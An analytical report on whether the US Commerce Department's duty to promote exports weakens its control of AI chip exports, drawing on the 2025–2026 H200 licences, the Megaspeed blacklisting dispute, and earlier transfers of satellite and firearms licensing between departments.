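A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the announcement was a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it can take effect, so that Congress can reject it. Commerce argued that the press release only began the process of repeal and described how the department would use its discretion. GAO accepted this argument for the planned repeal, which had not happened yet, but rejected it for the decision to stop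 enforcement, because that decision was final and suspended the rule's requirements for every exporter at once.

The opinion did not restore the rule, because GAO cannot force an agency to act. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the rule six months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster, the repeal dropped the control on model weights but kept the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made advanced chips.

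GAO also concluded that Commerce had used authority that Congress gave it, rather than acting as a "mere conduit for presidential action". That is legally correct, but politically Lutnick could hardly have kept enforcing a Biden rule that Trump opposed. A defence secretary would have had the same problem and could have announced the same decision.

### The suspended rule on subsidiaries

On 30 September 2025 BIS extended its blacklists to any company at least half-owned by firms on them. Until then, a blacklisted company could order controlled goods through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The Treasury already used a similar ownership test for its financial sanctions.

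China responded with sweeping controls on rare-earth minerals. According to TTNews' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms*, after Trump met President Xi Jinping in October, BIS suspended its affiliates rule for a year and China delayed an expansion of its rare-earth restrictions by 12 months. Commerce had presented the rule as a way to stop evasion, which the truce did not end.

The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. That day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to 10 January 2027. Its notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), gives no reason. On the same day, China's commerce ministry announced that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American organisations for another two months. The ministry said this was part of implementing what the two sides had agreed in trade talks, according to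 Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The matching dates strongly suggest that the affiliates rule is still a bargaining tool. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will take effect in January.

### The withdrawn draft and the export programme

Early in 2026 Commerce tried to replace Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. Its sixth draft would have required foreign buyers of AI chips to get American licences, according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*. The draft would have tied large purchases to investment in the United States or to security guarantees. The guarantees could have served AI safety, much like the security conditions in Biden's rule, but the investment would have helped only the American economy.

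Lutnick had to sign the draft before it could leave the Commerce Department for review across government. A White House official then told Axios that it did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls, and Commerce later withdrew it. In this case Commerce, which has a duty to promote exports, proposed broader controls than the president wanted. It may have valued the draft partly as a way to extract investment, but exporters still disliked it, and one industry source called it "diffusion 2.0".

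Meanwhile, another arm of Commerce, the International Trade Administration, was working to sell the same technology. It runs the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered the department to set up in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications for foreign customers. The Secretary of Commerce selects the packages after consulting other departments. The selected groups can get help such as federal loans and loan guarantees, but they must still comply with export controls.

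Lutnick therefore has a clear dual mandate, since he oversees both the selection of the packages and the bureau that licenses the chips in them. This probably matters little for China, because the programme is meant for countries "willing to join America's AI alliance", according to the government's AI Action Plan (quoted by Miller & Chevalier). The conflict is more likely to arise over countries that are friendly to the United States but might let chips leak to China. So far, though, the goal of promoting sales has not overridden licensing, as slow licences held up exports that the president wanted.

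### Would another ministry have decided differently?

The H200 sales would probably have gone ahead even if a department other than Commerce had controlled export licensing. Trump announced them personally, after a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang, who could reach the president without going through Commerce. If the Defense Department had held the licensing power, its secretary would have had to carry out the decision or resign.

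Moving the power to the Treasury might have made even less difference. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List, but after Mast released the licence records he said that Nvidia's exports to China needed no further restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Bessent also led the American side in the 2025 trade talks with China, so if the Treasury had held the power, he would have both negotiated the truce and controlled the affiliates rule.

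Commerce had more freedom over how many H200 licences to grant, to whom and how quickly. Stanciuc, citing The Information, writes that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals while many ordinary applicants waited. Three people with knowledge of the matter described the pressure, and two of them said Kessler had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. If the report is accurate, a defence ministry would probably have refused some of those licences, or at least taken longer over them. Licensing sales to companies on its own list would also have been awkward. It is unclear how many chips this would have affected, and Beijing's import limits reduced the practical difference.

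Trump's wishes explain less of Commerce's behavior in cases where he asked for tighter controls. According to Caputo and Curi, Trump approved action against suspected chip smuggling three times in 2026, and Lutnick and Kessler resisted it. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick over the issue and would not immediately comment on the rest of the account. Trump and Lutnick agreed on the H200, so that case cannot show what Commerce does when the president wants restraint and the industry does not.

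## Enforcement against chip diversion and the Megaspeed dispute

Limits on who may use a chip have little effect unless someone checks after delivery. BIS employs special agents to investigate suspected violations and posts export control officers to American embassies and consulates. These officers carry out end-use checks, visiting foreign buyers to see whether controlled goods are at the location listed in the paperwork and whether the buyer is using them as promised.

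### The size of the force and of the problem

In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The region includes Singapore and Malaysia, two of the places where American officials most suspect diversion.

For fiscal 2026 the administration asked Congress for about $300 million for BIS, up from $191 million the year before. Congress gave the bureau about $235 million, less than half the requested increase. Commerce wanted to spend more on enforcement than Congress would fund, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the department prefers weak enforcement. But the administration's own budget office had blocked some of the bureau's money in 2025.

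Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence consists of resellers' offers, press reports and court cases, which may overlap or may miss most of the trade. BIS approved 879,000 chips for China within six months in 2026, about six times the median estimate, so legal sales could have mattered more than smuggling if Beijing had let those chips in.

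In a joint statement with Commerce on 17 November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) said that 17 people had been charged in six investigations under President Trump over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $2 billion would buy nearly 70,000 chips, so these cases are not trivial even compared with the 140,000 estimate. Not all of the charges will necessarily end in convictions.

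The statement also credits Commerce with an "eighteen-fold increase" in export-control penalties compared with the Biden administration, but gives neither total. BIS imposed its largest penalty of the Biden years, $300 million, on the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023. Eighteen times that penalty alone would be $5.4 billion, so the comparison probably uses a narrower measure, such as a single year.

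Penalty totals are a poor guide to chip diversion. Seagate's penalty was for selling disk drives to Huawei, and the two large settlements of Trump's second term, with Cadence in 2025 and Applied Materials in 2026, concerned chip-design software and chipmaking equipment. All three were established American companies with lawyers, a reputation and money to pay a fine, unlike a reseller that exists for a few months.

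### Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad

Chinese companies can obtain advanced chips without smuggling by buying them through subsidiaries in third countries. Since October 2023 BIS has required a licence for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, even when the delivery address is elsewhere. BIS restated this requirement in guidance on 31 May 2026, prompting critics to claim that it had long failed to enforce it. Officials denied that there had been a gap.

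The wording of the guidance favours the officials, since it told exporters to keep applying for licences. But Commerce had helped create the confusion when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, which left exporters to work out which older requirements still applied. The number of licences they sought for such sales between May 2025 and May 2026 would do much to settle the dispute.

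If there was a gap, it may have been accidental. A department can leave gaps when it stops enforcing a complicated rule before it has written a replacement, and the bureau was losing experienced staff at the time. A defence ministry that handled the repeal the same way would have had the same problem.

The licence requirement also applied only to chips that a Chinese company bought. Until November 2026 it did not stop the company from renting them.

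### What investigators did about Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power in Southeast Asia. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, traces the company back to 2015. Megaspeed took its present name in March 2023 and became an official Nvidia cloud partner that November. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit, roughly $2.2 billion, at the end of 2024.

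One of Megaspeed's customers was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies around $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity, according to an unnamed Reuters source. The source said such prepayments are common in the data-centre business. Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips abroad at the time, so the size of the deal is not evidence of diversion.

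Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. According to the joint statement, investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents carried out an end-use check in Singapore with local police and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

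Press reports give two accounts of why Commerce's own investigation stopped. The Taiwanese reporter 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, relays a New York Times report that it stopped after Nvidia's general counsel approached the investigators and cited a senior Commerce official's consent. Commerce officials answered that the senior official had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered in the case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to prosecutors.

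Both accounts could be true, since Nvidia may have complained and Justice may have asked for the case. Agencies often pause civil inquiries to avoid interfering with a criminal one. That would explain why BIS stopped interviewing people, but not why it kept Megaspeed off the Entity List. A listing requires no proof of a crime, and BIS eventually listed the company while the criminal investigation was still open.

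The Justice Department has no duty to promote exports, but by late November 2026 it had announced no charges in the 17 months since the end-use check. Criminal cases need stronger evidence and take longer than a listing, so its pace is not directly comparable with Commerce's. Singapore's authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. In November 2026 they said they had received only "limited" help with their inquiry into AI chip deals, despite repeated requests to the FBI and the Justice Department. Moving the case out of Commerce therefore did not obviously speed it up.

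Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says it follows American and local law, and has hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal investigation. No authority has found that it broke the export rules.

### How a company gets onto the Entity List

An interdepartmental body called the End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, its members are the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy "and, where appropriate, the Treasury". Commerce chairs the committee. Adding a company requires a majority vote, while removing one or changing its entry requires a unanimous vote. The chair cannot decide alone, whereas the chair of the Operating Committee can do so for licences.

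Under the committee's published procedures, any member may propose a company to the chair. The committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless every member agrees to wait. A department that disagrees with the result can appeal as it would over a disputed licence, up to the president. A vote to add a company counts as every member's clearance to publish the new entry in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette.

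In a television interview on 13 November 2026, Bessent complained that "Commerce has the pen", although the Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative wanted the listing. Lotz reports that Bessent also said questions about "their internal processes" were for Commerce. The complaint is the strongest evidence in the dispute, because a cabinet secretary made it publicly about a colleague. But Bessent was defending the Treasury during a scandal and had an interest in placing the blame elsewhere.

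Four agencies were against one, but the Trade Representative, one of the four, has no seat on the committee. If the Treasury did not take part, State and Defense had two of the four votes and needed Energy, which Bessent did not mention. If the Treasury took part, the three departments had three of the five votes, a majority even if Commerce and Energy both voted against them.

| Who votes | For listing, by Bessent's account | Commerce against, Energy in favour | Commerce and Energy both against |
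|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, State, Defense, Energy | State, Defense | Passes 3–1 | Ties 2–2 |
| The same four and the Treasury | State, Defense, Treasury | Passes 4–1 | Passes 3–2 |

A no vote from Commerce should not have stopped the matter even if it produced a tie, because the procedures send a question without a majority to the next level. Commerce could still have blocked the entry by waiting, since the 30 days begin only when the chair, a Commerce official, circulates a proposal. After a vote, BIS has to prepare and publish the entry, and the procedures set no deadline for that.

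Neither Bessent nor the Axios reports on the dispute mention a vote before November. The other departments may never have submitted a formal proposal and may have argued their case in White House meetings instead. If so, they had a remedy they did not use, and "Commerce has the pen" is only part of the explanation. If the chair received a proposal and did not circulate it, the chair would bear much more of the blame.

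### Three approvals from the president

The most detailed account of the delay comes from Axios, where Caputo and Curi cited six anonymous senior sources who had heard the discussions or been briefed on them. The sources said Trump gave his three approvals, which Lutnick and Kessler resisted, in May, in August and on 5 November 2026.

On 5 November, the sources said, Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Marco Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser, pressed Lutnick in the White House Situation Room. Lutnick seemed to agree but wanted to check with the president. The group went to the Oval Office that afternoon, where Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war with China. Trump sided with the others. Lutnick then offered to come back with options, but the others told him the decision had been made. The controls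 had still not appeared when Axios published the story six days later.

A companion story, *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), dates the pressure to autumn 2025. Its sources said Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts against Megaspeed because he feared escalating the trade conflict. The same two reporters wrote both stories within a few hours, probably from overlapping sources, so the second does little to corroborate the first.

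Commerce at first denied only that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. The joint statement of 17 November was meant to correct "inaccurate information" in the press. It praised Commerce for its work on Megaspeed but did not explain why the company was still not on the Entity List.

The six sources seem to come mostly from the side that wanted the listing, and their account makes that side look good. Bessent's public remarks confirm the months of disagreement but not the three approvals. It is also unclear exactly what Trump approved in May and August, because the account describes action against suspected diversion in general, not a signed order to list Megaspeed.

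One official told Axios that Lutnick had earlier met Trump in private to try to change his mind about the limits. If he succeeded, the delay after May was partly the president's own decision. Trump's later comment that he understood both sides would fit this account. The available evidence does not fully establish whether Lutnick persuaded the president to wait or ignored his order.

### The listing of 23 November

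BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 18 days after the reported Oval Office meeting and ten days after Bessent's interview. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) lists seven companies in the rule, including Speedmatrix, a Thai affiliate and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. The companies now need a licence for everything the export regulations cover, and BIS will deny applications by default.

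The rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but does not allege that diversion has taken place. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex erroneous, says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips, and promises to pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights.

Lutnick's department did the work in less than three weeks once it wanted to list the company or could no longer avoid it. The law did not change between May and November, and BIS did not hire a new team, so neither legal authority nor staffing explains the earlier delay.

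The delay probably did less harm than the scandal suggests, because Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. But other suppliers could still deal with it, and a listing does not remove chips already in a data centre. A regulator using the same tool against a dangerous training run would have to act much faster, because a large run may last only a few months and Commerce took about two years to get from suspicion to a listing.

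Megaspeed was the first addition to the trade blacklist since October 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). Commerce had added nobody for over a year, so it had not singled out Megaspeed for protection. The halt began around the time of the trade truce with China, in which BIS also suspended its rule on blacklisted companies' subsidiaries.

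### The remote-access rule

BIS announced the remote-access rule on 15 November, during the dispute, and it took effect four days later. It addresses the rental arrangements that the older controls did not cover.

The bureau largely created this gap itself. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network did not fall under the export regulations. BIS confirmed this view in 2014. At that time, customers mostly rented servers to run ordinary business software, so the opinion did little harm. It became important when Chinese developers could rent thousands of chips they were not allowed to buy.

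The new rule narrows BIS's old position, but BIS still does not treat the rental itself as an export. The licence requirement applies to exports of chips, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. The rule therefore seems harder to apply to chips that were already in place on 19 November, unless their owner moves or resells them.

The rule's other weak point is that it relies on what exporters know. A chip seller must know something about its customer's customers, who may change after delivery. The duty on data centres to identify their end users should help, but the few officers BIS has abroad still have to check the answers.

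The interim final rule took effect before the public could comment. Companies can comment until 18 January 2027, 60 days after publication, and BIS may change the rule in response. Some companies have 90 days to comply with certain requirements.

Agencies rarely credit others with writing their regulations, but BIS credited this one to the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. Lutnick's department may have wanted to show that it was acting, or to let companies know whom to blame. Either way, the White House got around a reluctant department without changing the law, because the president legally holds the power over exports.

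That makes the months of inaction on Megaspeed harder to blame on the department's legal position alone. If the president's staff could get a complicated rule written elsewhere and published under the bureau's name, they could presumably have done the same with a list of seven companies. They may not have tried until the press took an interest. The remote-access rule also seems to have come later than many people expected, since Wiley calls it "long-awaited".

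### A ministry or a minister?

According to Axios, Lutnick was afraid of a trade war with China. A secretary of state or of the Treasury could easily have had the same fear, so the reported arguments do not fit well with the simple explanation that Commerce's duty to promote exports led him to protect a large customer of an important American company.

Two of the officials on the other side also had trade responsibilities. Greer's office negotiates the country's trade agreements, and Bessent led the American side in the 2025 talks with Beijing. Both reportedly had as much reason as Lutnick to protect the truce, yet still wanted the listing. Trade responsibilities alone evidently do not make an official lenient. It may matter, though, that Commerce deals with chipmakers as clients and helps them find buyers, while Greer and Bessent mainly bargain with governments.

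Trump's truce, unlike the Commerce Department's duties or Lutnick's leadership, can explain why additions to the Entity List stopped that autumn. Earlier Commerce secretaries had the same duties and clients and used the list heavily. BIS added 140 entries in a single rule in December 2024, under President Biden, and about 80 more in March 2025, when Lutnick was already secretary.

The minister's personal role looks larger in 2026. If the Axios account is right, Trump was willing to make an exception for suspected chip diversion, and Lutnick and Kessler were not. Another commerce secretary might have carried out the decision in May. The account relies on anonymous sources, so this is not certain, but Bessent's statement and the quick listing in November both support it.

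Under the same president and the same law, State, Defense or the Treasury would probably have listed the company sooner if one of them had been in charge of the decision, since all three wanted it listed. But that depends on who ran those departments in 2026, and officials can more easily support a listing when they will not have to answer for the consequences. Reuters reported in 2023 that the State Department had held back export controls on Huawei to limit the damage to relations with China after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. The State Department does not sell chips, but its reason for waiting was much like the one Axios attributes to Lutnick.

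The chair's control over timing is a longer-lasting problem than Lutnick, because the next secretary will inherit it, as would any other department that took over the committee. Requiring a vote within 30 days of a member proposing a company, and publication by a fixed date after the vote, would remove most of the chair's power to delay, whichever department held the position. Bills in Congress would change the committee's voting rules.

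## Satellites and firearms: goods whose licensing moved between US departments

The United States has several times moved the licensing of a product from one department to another while the product stayed much the same. Commercial satellites went from the State Department to Commerce, back to State, and then mostly back to Commerce. Many firearms went from State to Commerce in 2020. No one can know how the Megaspeed dispute would have gone under another department, so these moves are the nearest thing to an experiment on placement. However, each move also put the goods under a different law.

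### Two departments, two laws

State licenses goods on the US Munitions List under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Commerce licenses dual-use items under its own statute, now the Export Control Reform Act. The table draws on comparisons GAO made in 1998 and updated for firearms in 2025.

| | State | Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| What the law asks officials to weigh | Security and foreign policy | Those two and economic interests |
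| Usual reviewers | State, often Defense | Commerce, State, Defense, Energy |
| Where a licence is needed | Almost everywhere | Depends on the item and the country |
| Notice to Congress | Sales above set values | Rarely |
| Registration | Yearly, with a fee | None |

Most of these differences come from the statutes. If Congress told the Secretary of Commerce to run the Munitions List, exporters would still have to register and Congress would still get its notices.

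Officials usually move goods to Commerce when they have already decided to relax the controls, and Congress moved satellites to State because it wanted stricter ones. What happened after each move therefore resulted partly from the policy that prompted it, not only from the change of department.

### Satellites launched from China

American companies began using Chinese rockets for commercial satellites in 1990. Joining a satellite to a rocket takes years of technical meetings, and the know-how involved can also make ballistic missiles more reliable. The United States therefore signed agreements with China, and later with Russia and Ukraine, that limited what engineers could disclose.

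In 1992 Commerce took over licences for satellites without certain militarily sensitive features, such as resistance to jamming, and State kept the rest. Commerce wanted to license all satellites, but the Secretary of State refused in October 1995. Commerce appealed to the White House, and President Clinton sided with Commerce in March 1996. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* describes his reasons as chiefly commercial, although his administration also used space cooperation to encourage China to control its missile exports.

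To reassure Defense and State, Commerce agreed to stricter rules for the satellites whose licensing it took over. The reviewing agencies would decide disputed licences by majority vote, instead of leaving them to the chair, a Commerce official. GAO found that Defense had still lost influence. State used to defer to Defense on security objections, but now Defense had to persuade a majority of agencies or appeal to the cabinet.

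A year later GAO reviewed the licences for 43 launch campaigns in China, Russia and Ukraine between 1989 and February 1999. Commerce had led on 32 of them and State on 11. State attached the same five safeguards to all of its campaigns, but Commerce omitted three of them from eight campaigns, seven of which were in China. The omitted safeguards were Defense Department monitors paid for by the exporter, a written plan for controlling technology, and an explicit duty to follow the agreement between the two governments.

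That looks like a clear effect of the department, but State had kept the more sensitive satellites until 1996, so the two groups were not quite alike. State and Defense had also reviewed the eight licences without asking for the missing safeguards. They assumed that the exporters would need a second licence from State, which would include the safeguards, but the exporters never applied for one.

Commerce officials also believed that their statute prohibited them from making exporters pay for monitors, because this amounted to charging a licence fee. But by 1997, after pressure from Defense and State, Commerce was requiring paid monitors on every campaign, so it evidently had more choice than it had claimed.

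All eight licences were issued between February 1994 and February 1996. They came under the 1992 partial transfer, so Clinton's March 1996 decision cannot have caused them. Commerce became stricter after it gained the remaining satellites.

The most serious leaks came from investigations of failed launches. GAO reports that Hughes and Loral, two American satellite makers, allegedly gave China information in 1995 and 1996 that could improve its rockets and missiles. Commerce had told Hughes that it could hand over its failure report without a licence, and had not informed State or Defense, even though the data clearly fell under State's authority. State seems very unlikely to have made that mistake. But safeguards did not prevent every leak. Commerce had attached all of State's safeguards to the Asiasat 2 campaign, yet another company helped China with a satellite motor during it.

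Reports of these transfers led the House of Representatives to set up a select committee, the Cox Committee, chaired by Christopher Cox. In October 1998, before the committee's public report came out, Congress passed a law returning the licensing of all commercial satellites to State from 15 March 1999. The law also led Defense to set up a dedicated monitoring organisation, which would have helped whichever department issued the licences. The committee's public report, released in May 1999, concluded that the companies had harmed national security.

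By September 1998, neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had refused a licence for a satellite launch. Which department licensed a satellite affected the conditions on its launch much more than whether the launch went ahead. The main exception came in 1993, when the United States imposed missile sanctions on China. Officials then stopped approving satellites on State's list but approved those on Commerce's list.

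### Delays and lost orders

In 2001 GAO found that licence reviews took an average of 46 days at State and 50 at Commerce, across all goods. State's median review time doubled from 13 days in 2002 to 26 in 2006, and its backlog passed 10,000 cases, according to GAO findings reported by DefenceTalk. Commerce's times stayed fairly stable.

These figures understate the burden on satellite makers, because State required separate licences for the satellite, the technical data and other activities. The 43 launch campaigns needed more than 100 licences. A firm could wait longer at State even if State processed each licence just as quickly.

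American manufacturers' share of the world market fell after 1999, but estimates of the fall vary widely. The Space Review put the share at 83% on average before the change and 50% afterwards. Mowry (2000), in *Common Ground*, gave 75% for 1995 to 1999 and 38% for the first seven months of 2000. The Satellite Industry Association's figure for all of 2000 was 45%, according to SpaceDaily (2001). An article in Breaking Defense cites a fall from about 70% to less than 30% by 2008, and a trade association's estimate of $21 billion in lost revenue over ten years.

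The starting point matters a great deal. A study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used 63% for 1996 to 1998, which is 20 points below The Space Review's figure. CSIS later re-examined that study. So few satellites are ordered that a handful of orders can also shift the percentages. In 2004, with State still in charge of licensing, American firms won orders for nine of the 12 commercial communications satellites, or 75%.

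American firms probably lost some orders because of export rules, since European makers advertised satellites that were free of American controls. But competition was also growing. CSIS's *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* describes how the end of the Cold War pushed Russian and American space companies into the commercial market, while governments in Europe, Japan, China and India built up their own satellite industries. Mowry's article also reports that worldwide manufacturing revenue fell after 1998, so American firms were competing for a shrinking market.

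The 1998 law had put satellites and their parts under arms-export rules regardless of their sensitivity. Defense and State published a joint report on those controls in April 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*. Congress then restored the president's power to remove satellites from those rules, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce in 2014. But Congress banned sending the transferred satellites to China or launching them there unless the president grants a waiver. This left Commerce with much less discretion over the exports that had caused the scandal.

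### Firearms after 2020

In March 2020 Commerce took over licensing for most non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms up to .50 calibre, while State kept licensing for fully automatic ones. GAO compared the three fiscal years before the change with three after it.

| | Under State, 2017–2019 | Under Commerce, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exports, in 2023 dollars | $960 million | $1,032 million |
| Exports to 36 high-risk countries | $63 million | $101 million |
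| Applications decided | 31,176 | 19,026 |
| Share approved | 82% | 94% |
| Value of approved licences | $7.2 billion | $12.2 billion |
| End-use checks | 376 | 310 |
| Checks with a favourable result | 73% | 92% |

The export figures, the most reliable part of the comparison, show a rise of only 7%, but sales to the 36 countries where State and Commerce later saw a high risk of diversion or misuse rose by 60%. Sales to Pakistan, Guatemala and Panama rose by a combined $35 million or so, nearly as much as the net rise of $38 million, while sales to Paraguay fell from $10 million to almost nothing. Events abroad also had a large effect. Brazil, which is not on the high-risk list, relaxed its import rules in 2019, and American firearm exports there more than tripled.

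GAO warns against comparing the licence figures directly, because they cover different goods and different rules. State allowed one end user per licence and required a purchase order. Commerce allowed several end users and usually did not require an order, so an exporter could get a licence for far more than it expected to sell. The Forum on the Arms Trade's *Transfer of Arms and Ammunition (USML Cat I-III) to Commerce* counts $15.7 billion in approvals during Commerce's first 16 months, against about $9 billion a year under State. That is an annual increase of roughly 30% in the value of approvals, which does not measure actual sales.

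Commerce's process also involved more departments. Defense had declined to review these firearms licences while State issued them, but began reviewing them when Commerce took over licensing. State could still object, but in 2020 it told Commerce not to send it certain types of application for 47 countries. Staff in the State bureaus that GAO interviewed did not know about these instructions. In a couple of cases one bureau would have recommended refusal but missed the deadline, and Commerce approved the exports.

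Congress lost information because of the change in statute. The arms-export law had required the government to notify Congress of firearm sales above $1 million. Security Assistance Monitor's *The Firearm Sales Lawmakers Would Have Missed in 2019* (2020) looked at which 2019 sales would have gone unreported under the new rules. BIS later restored notices for some large semi-automatic sales, but in 2024 the Center for American Progress was still asking for the $1 million threshold. Commerce can add such a requirement to its regulations without an act of Congress, so the change in statute does not fully explain the loss.

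The strongest evidence that the department mattered comes from the end-use checks. BIS had no export control officers covering Latin America or most of Africa, and sometimes asked trade-promotion officers from Commerce's International Trade Administration to visit buyers instead. These officers carried out 14 firearms checks in three years. In 11 of them, the officer was also responsible for recruiting foreign buyers for the SHOT Show, a large American gun fair. Twice, an officer signed up the companies under inspection as delegates while completing the checks.

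The 14 checks were about 5% of the total, and BIS used these officers because it had too few of its own. But most of the 14 took place before a licence was granted, when an unfavourable report could have stopped the sale. State also relies on embassy staff, but their job is not to find customers for the companies whose exports they check. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to control the conflict of interest.

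### Tightened in 2024, loosened in 2025

Commerce paused many firearms licences in October 2023 after it found that legally exported guns had reached the wrong hands. The assassin of a presidential candidate in Ecuador had used one licensed for export to Peru.

In May 2024 BIS began refusing firearms licences by default for private buyers in the 36 high-risk countries, and cut the life of a licence from four years to one. It also cancelled about 1,300 licences with an estimated $975 million of unused value. The State Department had drawn up the list of countries. Its officials had noticed, for example, 43 dealers in expensive firearms in Guatemala, where more than half the population lives in poverty.

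In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed all of these changes except some clarifications. It had tightened and then loosened the rules under the same statute within about a year and a half. The change of president in between, from Biden to Trump, explains the reversal much better than Commerce's duty to promote exports does, since that duty had not stopped the bureau from cancelling nearly a billion dollars' worth of licences.

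State has relaxed controls under Trump as well. In 2020 it had kept sound suppressors on its list because they help hide where a shot came from. In the Federal Register (2026), State said that suppressors for non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms no longer gave a critical military advantage. It transferred them to Commerce from 20 November 2026, citing wider civilian use, protection of hearing, foreign manufacturers and easier production. It also expected the change to give American industry better access to foreign markets.

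In April 2025, Trump ordered the State Department to limit its list to the most sensitive technologies. That order may explain why the department changed its position on suppressors, which were already widely available abroad in 2020.

Commerce expects the transfer of sound suppressors from State to bring it about 200 more licence applications a year, according to its companion rule in the Federal Register (2026). It will generally consider them case by case, but suppressors made only for shotguns can go to many allies without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the transfer a "deregulatory action" in *Department of Commerce Streamlines Export Controls for Sound Suppressors* (2026). Because the controls were relaxed as part of the decision to move the goods, later export figures will not show how Commerce differs from State as a regulator.

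### How far this carries over to AI chips

The president probably matters even more for chips than for firearms. Trump decided on the H200 chip himself, whereas thousands of firearms applications a year never reach the White House, so officials' habits can shape the results. The choice of department is more likely to affect less visible work, such as which conditions go on a licence and who inspects a data centre.

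The conflict over end-use checks could easily recur with chips, since Commerce also promotes American AI packages abroad and BIS is short of officers. There is no public evidence that a trade officer has inspected a data centre after helping an American company sell to it, but a rule against this would cost very little and would not require moving BIS out of Commerce.

Moving chips to State's list would be a much bigger change, because the arms-export law would normally then apply to them. Officials would no longer have to weigh lost sales, but companies would need licences to export even to close allies. The satellite industry's experience suggests that foreign buyers would then look for other suppliers. They would have fewer alternatives than satellite buyers did, since Nvidia has a stronger position than the American satellite makers had, though Huawei would readily take some of the orders.

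Commerce can also tighten chip controls while keeping charge of them, as it did with firearms. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers unusually prone to diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The list has the same weakness as the 36-country firearms list, because a later administration could remove it without asking Congress. The restrictions on private gun buyers in high-risk countries lasted less than two years, whereas the ban on launching American satellites from China has been in statute since 2013.

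## Nuclear, aviation and offshore drilling regulators separated from promotion

Governments have several times decided that an agency that promotes an industry should not also regulate it. The United States reached this conclusion for nuclear power in 1974, aviation in 1996 and offshore oil in 2010, and Japan reached it for nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. These cases are more direct evidence about dual mandates than the satellite and firearms transfers, because governments gave the conflict between promotion and restraint as a reason for each change.

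### Why one goal crowds out another

The economic theory goes back to *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which models a worker who divides limited attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding a measured task makes the worker try harder at it but draws attention away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing.

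Suppose a ministry has 100 hours a week to divide between winning export orders and checking foreign buyers. The value to the country is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other, so neglecting either greatly reduces it. An even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500. The minister then starts promoting staff who bring in orders, which are easy to count, while nobody can count the diversions that checks prevented. Staff shift to 90 hours on orders and 10 on checks. The value falls to 900, even though the hours spent on work the minister can see have risen by 80%.

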